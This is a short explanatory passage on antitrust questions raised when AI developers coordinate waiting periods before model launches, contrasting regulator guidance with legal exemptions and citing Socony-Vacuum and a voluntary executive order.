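The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts this question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In computer security, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and Congress passed an exemption for such sharing in 2015. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to withdraw if companies abuse it.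 But it covers only how regulators will act, so private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers can still sue.

A legally required waiting period for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so it may not offer the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies which had acted together to raise prices would not have gained immunity even if officials had tacitly approved. Each developer can still settle its own launch date with the government, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, provided the date doesn't depend on a deal with its rivals.
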